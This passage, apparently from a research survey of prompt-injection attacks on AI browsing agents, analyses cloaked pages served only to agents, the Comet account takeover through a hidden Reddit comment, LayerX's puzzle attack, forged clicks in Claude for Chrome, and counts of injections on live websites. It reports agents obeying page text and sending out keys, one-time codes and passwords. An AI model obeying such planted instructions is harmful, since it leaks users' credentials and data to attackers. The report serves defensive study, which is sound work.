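- unusual screen sizes, fonts or plugins, which are common in browsers that run without a visible window
- an IP address in a data centre, where many agents run and few people browse
- behaviour such as filling in a form instantly or never moving the mouse

The server sends the altered page only when the signs strongly suggest that the visitor is an agent. Everyone else gets the harmless page, including known security crawlers and visitors the server can't classify. The altered page may look identical to the harmless one but contain a hidden injection, or it may be entirely different.

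Zychlinski tested an internal website that served agents an entirely different page from the one people saw. People saw the documentation for a programming interface, while agents saw a demand to prove their identity with a secret key from an environment variable, a setting on the user's computer, along with the command for reading it. Once the agent sent the key, the server gave it the real documentation. The agent could then finish the user's task, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

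The test used Cursor, a coding tool whose agent can run commands, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded in all cases, but the paper does not report the number of trials or which signs the server checked. Many browsing agents have no access to environment variables, so the same request would fail against them. The cloaking was meant to hide the request from everyone except the agent, and did not make it more convincing.

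In October 2025, the AI security company SPLX tested a simpler form of cloaking that needed only one rule based on the user-agent string. Its researchers made a website for a fictional product designer, Zerphina Quortane. CyberScoop reported that people saw an ordinary professional biography, while AI crawlers such as those used by ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Atlas browser received a version full of negative comments about her. The Hacker News (2025) compared this to the old trick of showing search engines a special page to improve a site's ranking. The altered biography contained false information but no commands, so the test doesn't show whether these products would have followed instructions in it.

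### Why checking the address may find nothing

If a suspicious user opens the address the agent visited, the server returns a page with harmless content and source code because the user's browser shows none of the signs of an agent. The server also returns the harmless page to a security scanner that it recognises as a scanner or cannot classify. An investigator would need the copy that the agent received, or a scanner that looks enough like an agent to receive the altered page. A person watching the agent's browser window could also see the altered page, but not any text hidden within it.

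Surveys of the web can also miss text that sites show only to certain visitors, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge. When they reopened pages whose HTML had contained instructions, the text was gone in 1,583 of 4,608 cases. They checked by hand in an ordinary browser window, where a site hiding the text from them would look the same as one that had deleted it.

### How reliably websites can recognise agents

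A server receives a visitor's IP address, request headers and some details of the encrypted connection before it sends the page. Once the page has loaded, a script can examine the browser, but it can observe the visitor's behaviour only after some scrolling, typing and clicking. A server that cloaks its first response therefore has the least information for distinguishing an agent from a person.

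In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to use data from a single visit to distinguish six agents, conventional automation tools and people. It was right 81% of the time from the IP address and connection details, 93% from the browser's properties and 99% from everything combined. Agents running in the cloud were the easiest to recognise, and ChatGPT Agent identified itself in its request headers. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to recognise because they share the user's IP address and often the same browser. All the human visits came from two computers that also ran the local agents, so the test is weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake members of the public for agents.

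In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that identified six agents perfectly from complete visits. After three requests, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was just over 60%. The classifier had to name the particular agent, but an attacker may only need to tell agents from people. The human participants used a researcher's laptop, which may have made them easier to distinguish from the agents.

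Behaviour distinguishes agents from people most clearly. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. For instance, the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, while people moved theirs across the page. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements together were enough to identify almost every visitor correctly. On a task missing from the training data, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding the browser's properties kept it above 0.93.

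Ordinary bot detection is less effective against agents. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents in that study. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested two detectors that sorted visitors into people and bots, and they misclassified 34.5% and 39.1% of agents as people. Adding a separate category for agents eliminated these errors in a controlled test.

Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their browser settings to avoid recognition. Fayolle and colleagues found that existing stealth modes often made agents easier to recognize, because the altered settings contradicted each other. However, in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaded every check in their own benchmark.

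An attacker who wants to stay hidden must above all avoid showing the altered page to people. If 1% of 10,000 visitors are agents, and the server recognises 90% of the agents but mistakes 1% of the people for agents, it would send the altered page to 90 agents and 99 people. The attacker can reduce this risk by sending that page only to visitors that identify themselves as agents or show unmistakable signs of automation, but would then miss agents that do neither.

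### Should agents ignore what people cannot see?

Agents could discard HTML comments and white-on-white text with little downside, and this would stop some of the easiest attacks. Discarding all text that people can't see, however, would also remove things that agents need.

Many pages hide menus, date pickers and error messages until someone needs them. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that an agent may have to work out which control opens a hidden dropdown or date picker. Kang and colleagues' test site had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Kang and colleagues class these two as mainly reading the page's structure and the other four as working mainly from screenshots.

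Accessibility text is supposed to be invisible. A search button may show only a magnifying glass and have the word "Search" in its aria-label. Without that label, an agent that reads the accessibility tree would find a button with no name. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43% of the elements that needed a description in Android apps had none. For input controls the figure was 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a name.

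Attackers can put their instructions in plain view, as Guo and colleagues did with their login pop-up. They can also make text so faint that a person may miss it but a model can read it in a screenshot, as Liao and colleagues did at an opacity of 0.2.

Giving the agent a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree would let it check whether text is visible, but it may not make that check unprompted. In a comparison in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 trials with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with both. The comparison did not specifically test hidden text and was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Even a careful check would not expose a cloaked page like Zychlinski's, because the demand for a key would be visible in the agent's screenshot as well as in the HTML.

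## Attacks on released AI browsers and injections found on public websites

Most of the attacks described so far ran on test sites, often against agents that the researchers had built themselves, so they do not show how often such attacks work on released products or appear on public websites. News reports on that question often confuse demonstrations, discoveries and confirmed harm. In a demonstration, researchers attack a real product using their own accounts and test data. A discovery is an instruction to AI systems that someone else has put on a live page. Confirmed harm means that a user lost data or money because an agent obeyed an injection.

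Security companies have repeatedly demonstrated attacks on Comet and Claude for Chrome, and one academic survey confirmed 15,387 injections on public websites. None of the demonstrations or surveys covered here identifies a user who lost anything because a browsing agent followed an injection.

### From a Reddit comment to a one-time code

Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found a way to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account in July 2025. Brave published the attack the next month, in the post that Willison quoted. The attacker's text was in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user only had to open the post and click Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet then did the following:

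1. It opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read their email address.
2. It went to Perplexity's login page and entered that address, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was logged in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code.

The second step required a login page, which would not normally have appeared because the user was already logged in to Perplexity. The comment therefore sent Comet to Perplexity's usual address with an extra full stop after ".ai". Both versions lead to the same site, but browsers treat them as different hosts and, by design, do not share login cookies between them, so Comet arrived logged out.

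The attack required the user to be logged in to Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit in the same browser. Without access to Gmail, Comet could have revealed the email address but not the code. Brave published a video of the attack but no success rate. Brave had a commercial interest in the result because it was developing a rival agent, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later version had solved the problem, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then found that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack and reported it again, so it never confirmed a complete fix.

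Researchers have since found other ways to attack Comet. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes injections that reached Comet through screenshots. Brave reported the problem on 1 October and published it three weeks later. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, injected text made Comet open the user's account in 1Password, a password manager, and send the account's contents to the attacker. Comet could also change the account's password and copy the material needed to recover the account. Perplexity and 1Password worked with Zenity on stronger protections.

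### A puzzle that rewards wrong answers

In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack that worked on all six tools the company tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude for Chrome. LayerX named the attack BioShocking after the video game *BioShock*, whose main character has been conditioned to obey a certain phrase.

The user opens the attacker's page and asks the agent to solve a puzzle there. The first question is 2 + 2, and the page accepts only 5. Once the agent has worked out that the puzzle requires wrong answers, it reaches an instruction to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirects to a private code repository on GitHub, which the agent can open because the user is logged in. In the test, the agents copied a username and password for SSH, a system for controlling other computers remotely, and passed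 them to the attacker's page to finish the puzzle.

The user in this test had asked the agent to play a game, which meant following the page's instructions. The agent's clearer mistake was copying login details on GitHub after the redirect, since they had nothing to do with a sum. A framework could have detected the change of site by comparing the addresses before and after the redirect.

LayerX says the attack worked because the agents treated the puzzle as part of a fictional world where their safety rules did not apply. The test provides little support for this explanation, because LayerX reports no comparison with a page that made the same request without the puzzle. In several experiments described earlier, agents gave away passwords without any game. LayerX also does not report how many times it ran the attack on each tool.

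The vendors' responses, according to LayerX, were:

| Product | Date of report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

OpenAI has since retired Atlas, the only product for which LayerX recorded a fix. Comet and Claude for Chrome are still available. It is unclear whether the developers of the other three browsers changed anything. LayerX had found the problem in every product at least five months before it published in June, so the results describe older versions than the publication date suggests.

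The Hacker News (2026) reported that BioShocking had tricked the tools into sending a user's login details to an attacker. This describes the agents' behaviour correctly, but LayerX acted as both the user and the attacker, and the "credentials" were in a harmless text file. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, used the more cautious phrase "potential harm".

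### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Manifold Security's July 2026 attack on Claude for Chrome did not use text on a web page. The attacker needed a second browser extension on the user's computer, with the ability to run scripts on claude.ai. (In a summary of the findings, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, wrote that any extension could do it, which is too broad.)

The Hacker News (2026), which examined Claude for Chrome's code and confirmed the findings, reports that the extension has nine built-in tasks that a button on claude.ai can start. Three read the user's Gmail, their latest Google Doc with its comments, and their calendar. The second extension adds such a button to the page and clicks it with a script, which took six lines of code in Manifold's version. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this.

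By default, Claude for Chrome still asks the user to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on the CVSS scale in that mode. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately, and the rating rises to 9.6. Manifold also found that a setting in the web address of Claude's side panel could turn off the approval step. Only the extension could create that address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to use it.

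Manifold classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection, but Anthropic wrote the prompt that reaches the model. The attacker chooses when it runs but cannot change its wording. Starting one of these tasks doesn't by itself send the user's email to anyone. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) lists sending emails and changing documents among the possible consequences, while The Hacker News describes tasks that read. The flaw could be more dangerous when combined with a stored injection. An attacker could email instructions to the user and then use the forged click to make Claude read the inbox.

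Anthropic received the report on 21 May and acknowledged it the next day. It closed the forged-click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report. It closed the web-address report because only its own extension could set that option. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in the 7 July version, eight releases later, and The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July.

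The earlier report concerned ClaudeBleed, a flaw that LayerX found in April 2026. Claude for Chrome accepted any prompt from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts added by other extensions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks. This was a real improvement, but Manifold's attack shows that the extension still could not identify the source of a request.

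VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes a flaw from before ClaudeBleed that let an ordinary website send prompts to Claude as if the user had typed them. The security company Koi reported it on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 15 January 2026 by accepting messages only from a specific origin. This is the clearest confirmed fix among the cases described here, and it was possible because the flaw was in conventional code, which can check exactly where a message came from. Such a check could not have stopped the Comet attack, because the hostile comment was part of the page the user had asked Comet to read.

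Borah (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, a guide for companies considering the extension. Vendors can fix programming errors, but a patch does not reduce the authority an agent has while it works in someone's logged-in accounts.

### How common are injections on public pages?

Khodayari and colleagues provide the most detailed count of injections on live websites. Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive that collects web pages every month. They processed about half of the October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (the named servers in addresses, such as `www.example.com`).

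The researchers first gathered phrases used in known attacks, such as requests to ignore previous instructions. They varied the wording to produce 3,963 phrases and searched every page for all of them at once. This gave 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Two reviewers then sorted the matches into groups, checking many by hand, to separate instructions meant for AI systems from articles and tutorials that merely quoted them. They confirmed 12,075, or 43%. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which works out as follows:

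- 9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages in a million
- 285 hosts ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 hosts in a million

The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, search engines for servers connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The additional cases are useful for studying what injections contain, but not for estimating how common they are, because the researchers found them by searching for the phrases.

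The number of pages also exaggerates how many people are writing injections. A site owner can add one instruction to a template and have it appear on thousands of pages. 54 wording patterns accounted for 95% of the injections, and one pattern appeared on 1,463 pages but on only two hosts. The most common pattern told the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

Site owners had added about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar posts by ordinary visitors. The attackers in WASP and in Brave's test of Comet were in the same position as these visitors. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on others, and rates were comparatively low for banking and air travel, where a user might well ask an agent to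 fill in a form.

### Most of the instructions were not attempts to steal

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose. An injection could have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or spoil the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
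| Replace the AI's instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the AI's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

The paper classes the second and third groups as defensive, and disruption, promotion and theft as offensive. But disruption can also be defensive. A site owner who wants to stop AI companies from copying their writing might tell a crawler to output nonsense, and crawlers and scrapers were the main targets of such commands. The 8,894 disruptive injections are therefore poor evidence of criminal activity.

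Nine of the 13 attempts at theft targeted the AI's system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. Together, the 13 made up less than 0.1% of all the injections. The disruptive group also included 157 injections with commands that could do more damage, such as deleting files or database tables, if an agent had the access to run them.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. They conclude that injections tend to last. But the sample contains only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it leaves out injections that appeared and vanished before then. When the researchers later reopened the pages, about a third of the instructions in HTML elements were missing, which suggests that injections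 are less stable. The two checks covered different sets of injections, so the rates are not directly comparable.

### Google's 32% increase

Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl on 23 April 2026. Each monthly snapshot contains two to three billion pages. Google searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on the page, and had people check the results.

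Most of the injections Google found were pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep agents away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's computer, but these mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It did not find significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

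The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 cases or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion, so a difference in size could in principle account for the whole increase. The figure is some evidence of growing interest, but it does not show how large the threat is.

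### Requests for payment

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites, also in April 2026. Two were requests for money. One gave AI agents a PayPal link and directions for completing a $5,000 payment. The other used a page's metadata to direct agents to a donation link at the payment processor Stripe.

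Sewani concludes from the detail of the PayPal instructions that their author meant them for immediate use. But the instructions were in an HTML comment and the Stripe link was in a `meta` tag, so only an agent that reads a page's raw HTML or metadata would be likely to receive either request. The agent would also need a way to pay. Forcepoint reports no completed payment.

Some of the other eight were clearly not serious attacks. One asked for a poem about corn and another for the word "cows". A third requested a secret API key but told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the item players look for in hacking competitions, so the page may have been a puzzle. Sewani suggests that similar wording across sites points to organised tools, but Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition in their larger sample and concluded that it did not show coordination.

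*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, has a more convincing example of criminal use. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The seller had labelled the hiding methods in the code, which suggests a deliberate effort to get past automated review. Unit 42 also found a script that told agents to sign the user up for a paid subscription. The report rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, so a "critical" rating does not mean that the attack worked. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the glasses page had succeeded against a working review system.

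### Forms and cloned sites in the surveys

The surveys contain very few injections in forms. Khodayari and colleagues found three in `textarea` elements, which are form boxes for longer text. They also mention instructions in sign-up and other forms meant to identify AI visitors, for example by having any AI include a certain word in its answer, but do not count these separately. The seller of the military glasses put one copy of the instructions in a `textarea`, apparently just to hide it. The surveys do not describe any of these cases as a duplicated field like the one in EIA.

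No survey counts cloned sites. Unit 42 found one site that impersonated a betting company and had a message to AI systems in its footer claiming that it was the only official site. The fake DeBank site that Zscaler reported, described earlier, is similar. Neither Google nor Forcepoint describes an injection on a cloned site.

These low numbers are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the surveys searched for the wrong kind of text. A sentence telling the agent that this is the right box for the recipient's name contains no phrase about ignoring instructions. A fake login page can use the same words as a genuine one, and Guardio's copy of Walmart's website needed no injection. Searching for such ordinary text would produce a vast number of false matches. Even the existing search phrases match harmless instructions to AI systems, such as the note at the start of Unit 42's own article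 telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

### What a scan of public pages cannot see

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawlers. This excludes most social media, and Google is planning a separate study of injections there. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Google's scan focused on static sites such as blogs and forums.

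These surveys would therefore have missed several of the demonstrated attacks. The text in ForcedLeak was in a company's customer records, and an injection in an email is in a private inbox. A cloaked site could have sent the archive its harmless version. Manifold's forged click involved no hostile text on any page. The searches also covered only written text and known phrases, so they would miss instructions in images and could miss those in other languages.

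A fake shop may also appear and disappear between two monthly collections. Common Crawl finds many pages through links and site maps, so it may miss a new site that no other site links to. Khodayari and colleagues used Censys and Shodan partly to cover such sites, but searched both for the same kinds of phrases.

For these reasons, they describe their count as a lower limit on explicit injections in public text. The number of attacks could be lower, because the count includes thousands of instructions from site owners who only wanted to protect their work or identify bots.

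### Why confirmed harm is hard to find

The cryptocurrency wallet in Zscaler's study is the closest thing to evidence of a financial loss in these investigations, but Zscaler did not trace any of the money in it to an agent.

If attacks have succeeded, the victims may not know. In Zenity's attack on Comet, the user received a normal-looking answer while the attacker received the passwords. A victim who later found a strange payment or a locked account might blame a stolen password or an ordinary phishing email, especially if the hostile page had since changed. An investigator would need to know what the agent read and what it did next to connect the loss to an injection. The websites' records might not help much, because after an attack like Brave's, Gmail's could show only that the account's owner had opened an email, and Perplexity's only that someone had logged in with the correct code.

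## Why the same attacks work across agent frameworks

LayerX's puzzle worked on six products from six companies, and LoginTrap worked on all three frameworks that Guo and colleagues tested. Different programmers wrote these agents, so a bug in one program can't explain the results. The common cause could be the language models themselves or design choices that many frameworks share. Wu, Chen and colleagues tried to determine which in *Harness Matters* (November 2026).

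### Four stages between a request and a click

Wu and colleagues surveyed 40 research papers and 68 popular open-source projects, and divided the work of a framework into four stages:

1. **Interpreting the goal.** In 85% of the projects, a language model rewrites the user's request as a structured task. The others pass on the user's words unchanged.
2. **Perceiving the page.** The framework turns the page into text, a screenshot or both.
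3. **Planning.** The model chooses the next action or a series of steps. In 73% of the projects, a single component does all the planning. The other 27% divide the work among several, such as a planner and a checker.
4. **Executing.** The framework turns the plan into a browser operation, the step called grounding. About 84% of the projects do this with fixed rules and 16% with a language model.

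The last three stages repeat until the task ends. An injected instruction enters when the framework perceives the page, after it has interpreted the goal. Agent-E's goal interpreter stopped 82.71% of attacks in which the user asked for something harmful, but it has nothing harmful to detect when the user's request is innocent and the malicious instruction is on the page.

### Separating a defence from an inability

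WebTrap Farm is a set of tests with 158 injection tasks, 187 tasks on deceptively designed pages, and 160 tasks in which the user makes a harmful request. The deceptive pages use pop-ups, advertisements, extra form fields and preselected options. In the injection and deceptive-page tasks, the attacker wants the agent to enter sensitive information, download a file or grant a permission. Scripts on the test pages record what each agent clicks and types, so the same tests can be run on closed commercial products and open-source ones.

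An agent that doesn't take the harmful action may have resisted the attack, or it may simply have failed to operate the page. Each attack task therefore has a harmless partner. If an attack tries to make the agent download a file, for instance, the partner removes the attack and has the user ask for the download. An agent that fails the attack task but completes its partner has resisted the attack. If it fails both, the researchers leave the task out:

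attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ (successful attacks + resisted attacks)

Suppose an agent takes the harmful action in 20 of 100 tasks, resists in 40 and cannot do the other 40. Its attack success rate is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%, whereas counting all 100 tasks would give 20%. The defence success rate is the remaining 67%.

Wu and colleagues tested four open-source frameworks in six set-ups, each with seven backend models. They also tested two commercial agents with their default models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the open-source figures averaged over the seven models:

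| Agent | Injection | Deceptive pages |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.44 | 54.37 |
| Browser Use (screenshots) | 40.55 | 36.17 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.79 | 42.83 |
| Browser Use (text) | 35.38 | 37.13 |
| Agent-E | 25.16 | 23.01 |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.67 | 22.12 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.29 | 25.51 |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.04 | 24.02 |

No agent resisted every attack. Skyvern 2.0's injection rate was about five times that of the version it replaced, so newer frameworks are not necessarily safer. The two Browser Use set-ups differ only in how they perceive the page, and their injection rates were about five percentage points apart, so the choice between text and screenshots explains little of the gap between SeeAct and Skyvern 1.0. The commercial agents did better than most of the open-source ones, but the test can't separate the effect of their models from that of their frameworks.

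The seven backend models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Newer models have superseded all the OpenAI and Anthropic ones. Studies described earlier used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Alibaba has since released Qwen3.7. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing frameworks that run the same models than for judging today's agents.

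### How much the framework changes the result

With GPT-4o as the backend model in every set-up, the defence success rate ranged from 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0 to 83.79% in Agent-E. These figures combine injection, deceptive pages and harmful user requests. A few results from the same comparison, in per cent, show how the effect of changing the model depends on the framework:

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
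|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 83.79 | 76.21 | 75.19 |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 61.94 | 84.86 | 91.55 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 42.89 | 70.48 | 77.59 |

Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the defence rate by about 30 percentage points in Skyvern 1.0 and lowered it by about 9 in Agent-E. A developer who chose between the two models by testing defence rates only in Skyvern would have picked the one with the lower defence rate in Agent-E.

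Wu and colleagues checked these patterns with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of an outcome:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = framework + model + (framework × model) + attack type + task

Here *p* is the probability of a given security outcome, such as a successful attack. The task term accounts for differences in task difficulty. The product of framework and model is their interaction, which allows a model to be safer in one framework than its average would suggest. All three effects were statistically significant, with *p*-values below 10⁻⁴⁵. They remained significant when the researchers made extreme assumptions about the tasks they had excluded because the agent could not do them.

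The *p*-values are so small partly because the test included 21,210 runs (six set-ups × seven models × 505 tasks), enough to detect even small differences. The percentages better show how much each factor matters. For injection alone, the models' average attack success rates varied only from 27.78% to 37.59%, while the open-source frameworks' rates varied from 8.04% to 49.44%. For harmful user requests, the models' rates varied much more, from 3.25% to 57.94%. Much of the model effect in the regression may therefore come from how models respond to harmful users rather than to hostile pages.

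### What the frameworks have in common

All these frameworks put the user's task and the page's content in the same model input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because no patch can remove their tendency to confuse data with instructions.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal confusion about the source of text. Developers use tags to mark whether text came from the user, a tool such as a browser, or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained a classifier to use a model's internal activity to identify the tag around a passage. They used the same passages with every tag so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they gave models text written like a user's message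 but tagged as a tool's output, the classifier mostly identified it as the user's.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured confusion to 70% at the highest. This is good evidence that the way a text is written can outweigh its tag. Any framework that relies on tags alone will share this weakness, whatever the rest of its design.

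Agents also can't ignore every instruction on a page, because a genuine form may tell visitors to accept the terms, enter a date in a certain format or download a document first. An attacker's request to download a file can have the same wording as a genuine one.

Once the model has accepted the attacker's request, each remaining step may look like ordinary browsing. To find out where agents stopped attacks, Wu and colleagues examined the logs of the open-source frameworks. For each stage, they calculated the share of attacks stopped there out of those that had got past the earlier stages. The results for injection and deceptive pages combined were, in per cent:

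| Framework | Perceiving | Planning | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 10.23 | 35.02 | 1.63 |
| Browser Use (text) | 18.93 | 44.32 | 0.00 |
| Browser Use (screenshots) | 9.96 | 47.22 | 0.00 |
| Agent-E | 78.99 | 10.65 | 0.00 |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 15.38 | 78.17 | 0.00 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 11.83 | 51.44 | 4.07 |

Agent-E, for example, stopped about 79% of attacks when it perceived the page. Its planning stage stopped 10.65% of the rest, or about 2% of all attacks.

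Almost no attacks failed at the executing stage. By then, the attack consists of a click on a button or a number, such as a card number, typed into a box, and either could be part of the user's task. Harmful user requests are easier to recognise at this stage, and SeeAct stopped 26.94% of those that reached it, while Skyvern 2.0 stopped 23.51%. Both use a language model for grounding, and the model sometimes refuses when the text to be typed is abusive.

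The other four set-ups use fixed rules for grounding and stopped nothing at this stage, even when the user's request was harmful. Their rules find the chosen element and carry out the operation without checking whether it serves the user's task. Fixed rules could check this, for example by blocking the entry of a card number on a site the user hasn't named, but these frameworks have no such rules.

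### When a page's instruction becomes part of the plan

A framework that divides work among components can make an instruction from a page look more trustworthy than it is. In Agent-E's logs, Wu and colleagues found cases where one component summarised a hostile page as a plan, including steps such as "download the required file before proceeding", and another component then carried out the plan as if it came from a trusted source. Syros and colleagues had found a related weakness in Agent-E, whose planner receives only a success or failure result for each step.

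Agent-E's low figure for planning may exaggerate the problem, because the attacks that reach its planner have already got past its perception filter and may be the hardest to detect. Wu and colleagues therefore changed individual features and repeated part of the test with GPT-4o, on 100 sampled tasks with hostile pages:

| Change | Stage measured | Stopped before (%) | Stopped after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
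| Remove the reminder of the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0's planning prompt | Planning | 70.73 | 54.05 |
| Give Agent-E's planner the user's original request | Planning | 19.35 | 43.59 |
| Let all page elements through Agent-E's filter | Perceiving | 56.94 | 50.70 |

The first two changes support the idea that a planner needs the user's own words to identify a step that doesn't belong. If an agent's plan contains only "download the file, then submit the form", the agent cannot detect that the user never wanted a file.

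These percentages come from small counts, however. The smallest whole numbers that fit Agent-E's results are 6 of 31 attacks stopped by the planner before the change and 17 of 39 after it. If those are the actual counts, 25 attacks got past the planner before and 22 after, so the overall benefit was much smaller than the percentages suggest. More attacks would have reached the planner in the second run because the perceiving stage stopped fewer. The change in Agent-E's filter lowered its rate by only about six percentage points, which could be chance in a sample this small.

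In comments published with the paper, the conference reviewers pointed out that other comparisons between designs are only observational. For instance, Skyvern 2.0 differs from Skyvern 1.0 in planning and grounding, so the higher attack rate could have come from either change or both. The results also don't show that dividing the work among several components is always harmful. Agent-E and Skyvern 2.0 both do this, yet Agent-E had one of the lowest injection rates.

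### A single agent compared with a team

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, August 2026) more directly tests the effect of dividing the work. A single agent and a team of seven were given the same tasks, tools, browser and model. In the team, a dispatcher passes the task to one of five specialists, such as a shopper or a file handler, and a separate credential manager looks up and enters saved passwords.

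In the first test, the user asked either a single agent or a team of agents to reply to an email and visit the product link in it. The link led to a fake Amazon login page at an address unrelated to Amazon. With GPT-5.4, the single agent gave away the username and password in 11% of 36 trials, and the team did so in 69%. Some of these trials added security instructions or extra reasoning. In the 12 trials of each arrangement that had neither, the single agent never leaked the login and the team leaked it 11 times. The other three models failed in at least 92% of trials in either arrangement, so dividing the work made little difference for them.

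The team lost information at each handover. The email agent found the link in a message from someone other than the user. The shopping agent, asked to check a product, found what looked like an Amazon login page and requested the user's Amazon password. The credential manager entered it without checking the address or the email. Each action was plausible on its own, but no agent compared where the link came from with where the password was going.

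In the second test, a purchase failed with an error message. The user had told the agent to look online for solutions, and the attacker had posted one on a forum. It told the agent to save the shop's session data, which can give access to a logged-in account, and upload it to a "validation" service. The percentages of trials in which the attacker received the data were:

| Model | Single agent | Team |
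|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 47 |

Judging from the logs, GPT-5.2's team probably only appeared safer than its single agent. In 22 of 26 failed attacks on teams using the GPT models, a team member had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. In those cases, the team had not recognised the attack but was unable to carry it out. The harmless partner tasks in *Harness Matters* are meant to distinguish this inability from recognising an attack.

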